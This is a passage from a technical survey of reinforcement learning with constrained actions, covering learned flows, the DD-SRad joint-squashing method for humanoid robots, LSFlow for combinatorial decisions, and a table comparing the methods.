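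FlowPG, one of the methods compared with ARAM, trains its flow on examples of admissible actions, which are hard to collect when Z is small. Brahmanage and colleagues avoid this by training on the amount of violation. For inequality limits *g*ⱼ(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0, they add up the excesses:

$$V(a,s) = \sum_j \max\big(g_j(a,s),\,0\big).$$

The flow *f* learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,1000\,V(f(z,s),s) - \log|\det J(z,s)|\,\big],$$

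where *z* is Gaussian noise and |det *J*| measures how much the flow expands volume near *z*. The first term moves samples into the admissible set and the second spreads them out. Without the second term, the flow could send everything to a single safe action. A violation of 0.01 reduces an action's target density by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The training needs no admissible examples, but it doesn't guarantee that every output is admissible, so Brahmanage and colleagues still project any output that violates a limit. They report less than a tenth as many violations as earlier methods on several benchmarks, with similar or better returns. Flows have particular difficulty when the admissible actions form separate regions. A flow is a smooth invertible map, so it can't split a connected region of noise into separate parts. If it covers the routes to the left and right of an obstacle,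 it will also produce a few commands in between.

A flow can also serve as a proposal for importance sampling because its density is known. The indicator then removes any unsafe actions the flow still proposes. CriticSMC could use such a learned proposal when there are many action dimensions.

### Tests with up to 17 joints

Liao and colleagues tested larger robots with limits on how quickly each joint's command may change. They started from spherical radial squashing, which Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, had introduced. It converts any output *u* of the policy into an action inside a ball of radius *R* around a centre *c*:

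$$a = c + R\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+\lVert u\rVert^2}}.$$

This exactly covers a limit on the sum of squared commands. But separate rate limits for each joint form a box, and a ball inside it can be no wider than the slowest joint's limit allows. With the limits Liao and colleagues chose for a simulated Ant with eight joints, the ball covers about one part in 2,500 of the box. For a humanoid with 17 joints, it covers about one part in 900 billion.

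Their 2026 method, DD-SRad, therefore squashes each joint separately:

$$a_i = a_i^{\text{prev}} + R_i\,\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{1+u_i^2}}.$$

*R*ᵢ is the joint's rate limit, or the distance to the end of its range if that is smaller. An output of 1 uses 71% of the permitted change, and an output of 3 uses 95%. Large outputs still weaken the gradient, but less than with the more common tanh function. At *u* = 5, the slope is 1/133 of its maximum, compared with about 1/5,500 for tanh.

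The table shows each method's average return over five training runs. All methods use versions of soft actor-critic. Clipping here means cutting off each joint's change at its limit and using a critic that accounts for this. H1 and G1 are simulated versions of commercial humanoid robots, and their limits come from the manufacturer's specifications.

| Robot | Joints | Ball | Clipping | Separate tanh | DD-SRad |
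|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | 1,448 | 1,998 | 2,719 | 3,112 |
| H1, rough ground | 10 | 0.8 | 23.1 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| G1, flat ground | 13 | 1,312 | 5,213 | 5,145 | 5,473 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 2,742 | 5,204 | 4,868 | 5,620 |

The ball clearly failed on all four robots. DD-SRad's advantage over tanh is less certain, especially on Ant, where its standard deviation was 788. On rough ground, H1 still fell in 49% of episodes with DD-SRad, compared with 59% for tanh and 70% for clipping. All these methods satisfied the rate limits, so satisfying those limits evidently doesn't prevent falls.

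These results show that mapping methods can train robots with 17 joints when each joint has its own limit. They don't show whether the methods work with coupled limits, which are harder to handle. Among the experiments described so far, ARAM's come closest to testing this, with a shared limit on Ant's eight torques and a network task with 20 data flows, but ARAM used projection as a backup. Beyond six commands, only theory supports the cubic growth of hit-and-run, and the ray mask's advantage on coupled sets of that size is inferred from how little computation it needs.

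### Choosing among combinations

Some decisions consist of many yes-or-no choices. A health service that can test 10 out of 50 people has about 10 billion possible selections, and rules about who may be tested next exclude some of them. The program can't list all the options, and random selections would often break the rules.

Kong, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, leave admissibility to an optimisation solver. Their method, LSFlow, works in three steps:

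1. A flow model draws a list of costs *c*, one for each yes-or-no choice.
2. The solver finds the admissible selection *a* with the lowest total cost *c* · *a*.
3. The agent executes this selection.

Doubling all the costs doesn't change the lowest-cost selection, so only the direction of the cost vector matters, and the flow draws points on a sphere. Kong and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution over these points can reproduce any random policy over the admissible selections. The result doesn't hold for a drone's continuous commands, because a linear cost over a convex set always reaches its minimum on the boundary.

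To improve the policy, LSFlow draws cost lists, weights each by *e*^(*Q*/τ) and trains the flow on the weighted lists. These value weights, used earlier to select single actions, now shape the next policy. The critic estimates the value directly from the costs, so training the policy doesn't require a solver call for every sample. In one task, this cut the time for a policy update from about six minutes to less than a second.

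A tiny change in the costs can switch the solver to a different selection and make the value jump. LSFlow therefore averages the value over nearby points on the sphere. Too little averaging made learning unstable, and too much blurred real differences between selections.

Kong and colleagues tested scheduling, routing, assignment and intervention tasks:

| Method | Average reward | Average training time |
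|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 random admissible selections | 18.2 | 0.5 hours |
| SEQUOIA, which optimises a learned value network with a solver | 22.2 | 9.1 hours |
| SRL, which trains a deterministic policy through a solver | 22.9 | 3.9 hours |
| LSFlow | 27.6 | 1.3 hours |

LSFlow had the highest reward in every task. The first row also shows the limits of a fixed pool of candidates, even when all are admissible. In a simulation of testing for sexually transmitted infections, LSFlow found more cases than SRL with the same number of tests on the chlamydia and gonorrhoea networks, and about as many on the HIV network. LSFlow still has to run the solver for every decision, which could be too slow for a fast control loop.

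*Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler policy for similar problems. The policy outputs scores that estimate how each part of a decision affects future value, and an optimiser uses these scores to choose an admissible action. Standard PPO can train the policy without differentiating through the optimiser. Unlike LSFlow, this method can't represent every admissible policy, but in simulated queueing networks it was close to optimal on small problems and considerably better than the comparison methods on larger ones.

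### When to use which method

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about C(*s*), and on whether the agent really needs the truncated policy or just some policy that stays inside the set. For *d* commands:

| Situation | Method | Required knowledge of C(*s*) | Cost per action | Effect on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is admissible at least a few per cent of the time | Rejection with a cap and a fallback | A check for single actions | About 1/Z draws | Exact truncated policy, apart from the fallback |
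| Each command has its own limits and the policy draws commands independently | Direct truncated draws | Lower and upper limits | One draw per command | Exact truncated policy |
| The set is convex and Z is sometimes tiny | Hybrid of rejection and hit-and-run | A check and the boundary along a line | Up to 100 draws, then about *d*³ steps | Exact after rejection, approximate after the walk |
| The set is convex and speed matters more than the exact distribution | Ray mask | Centre and boundary distances | One draw and a boundary calculation | Moves admissible actions too; ordinary score stays valid |
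| The set is a zonotope with few generators | Generator mask | Centre and generators | One matrix multiplication | Gaussian before clipping |
| The policy rarely breaks a limit | Projection, with a penalty during training | Inequalities, preferably convex | A formula or a quadratic program | Piles up actions on the boundary |
| Joints have separate limits on their rate of change | DD-SRad | Each joint's limits and last command | One short formula per joint | Smoothly squeezed into the box |
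| The set has an awkward shape and there is time for pretraining | Learned flow with projection as backup | A measure of violation | One network pass, sometimes a projection | Learned; density known before projection |
| The action is a combination of many discrete choices | LSFlow | Constraints that a solver can handle | One flow sample and one solver call | Can represent any admissible policy |
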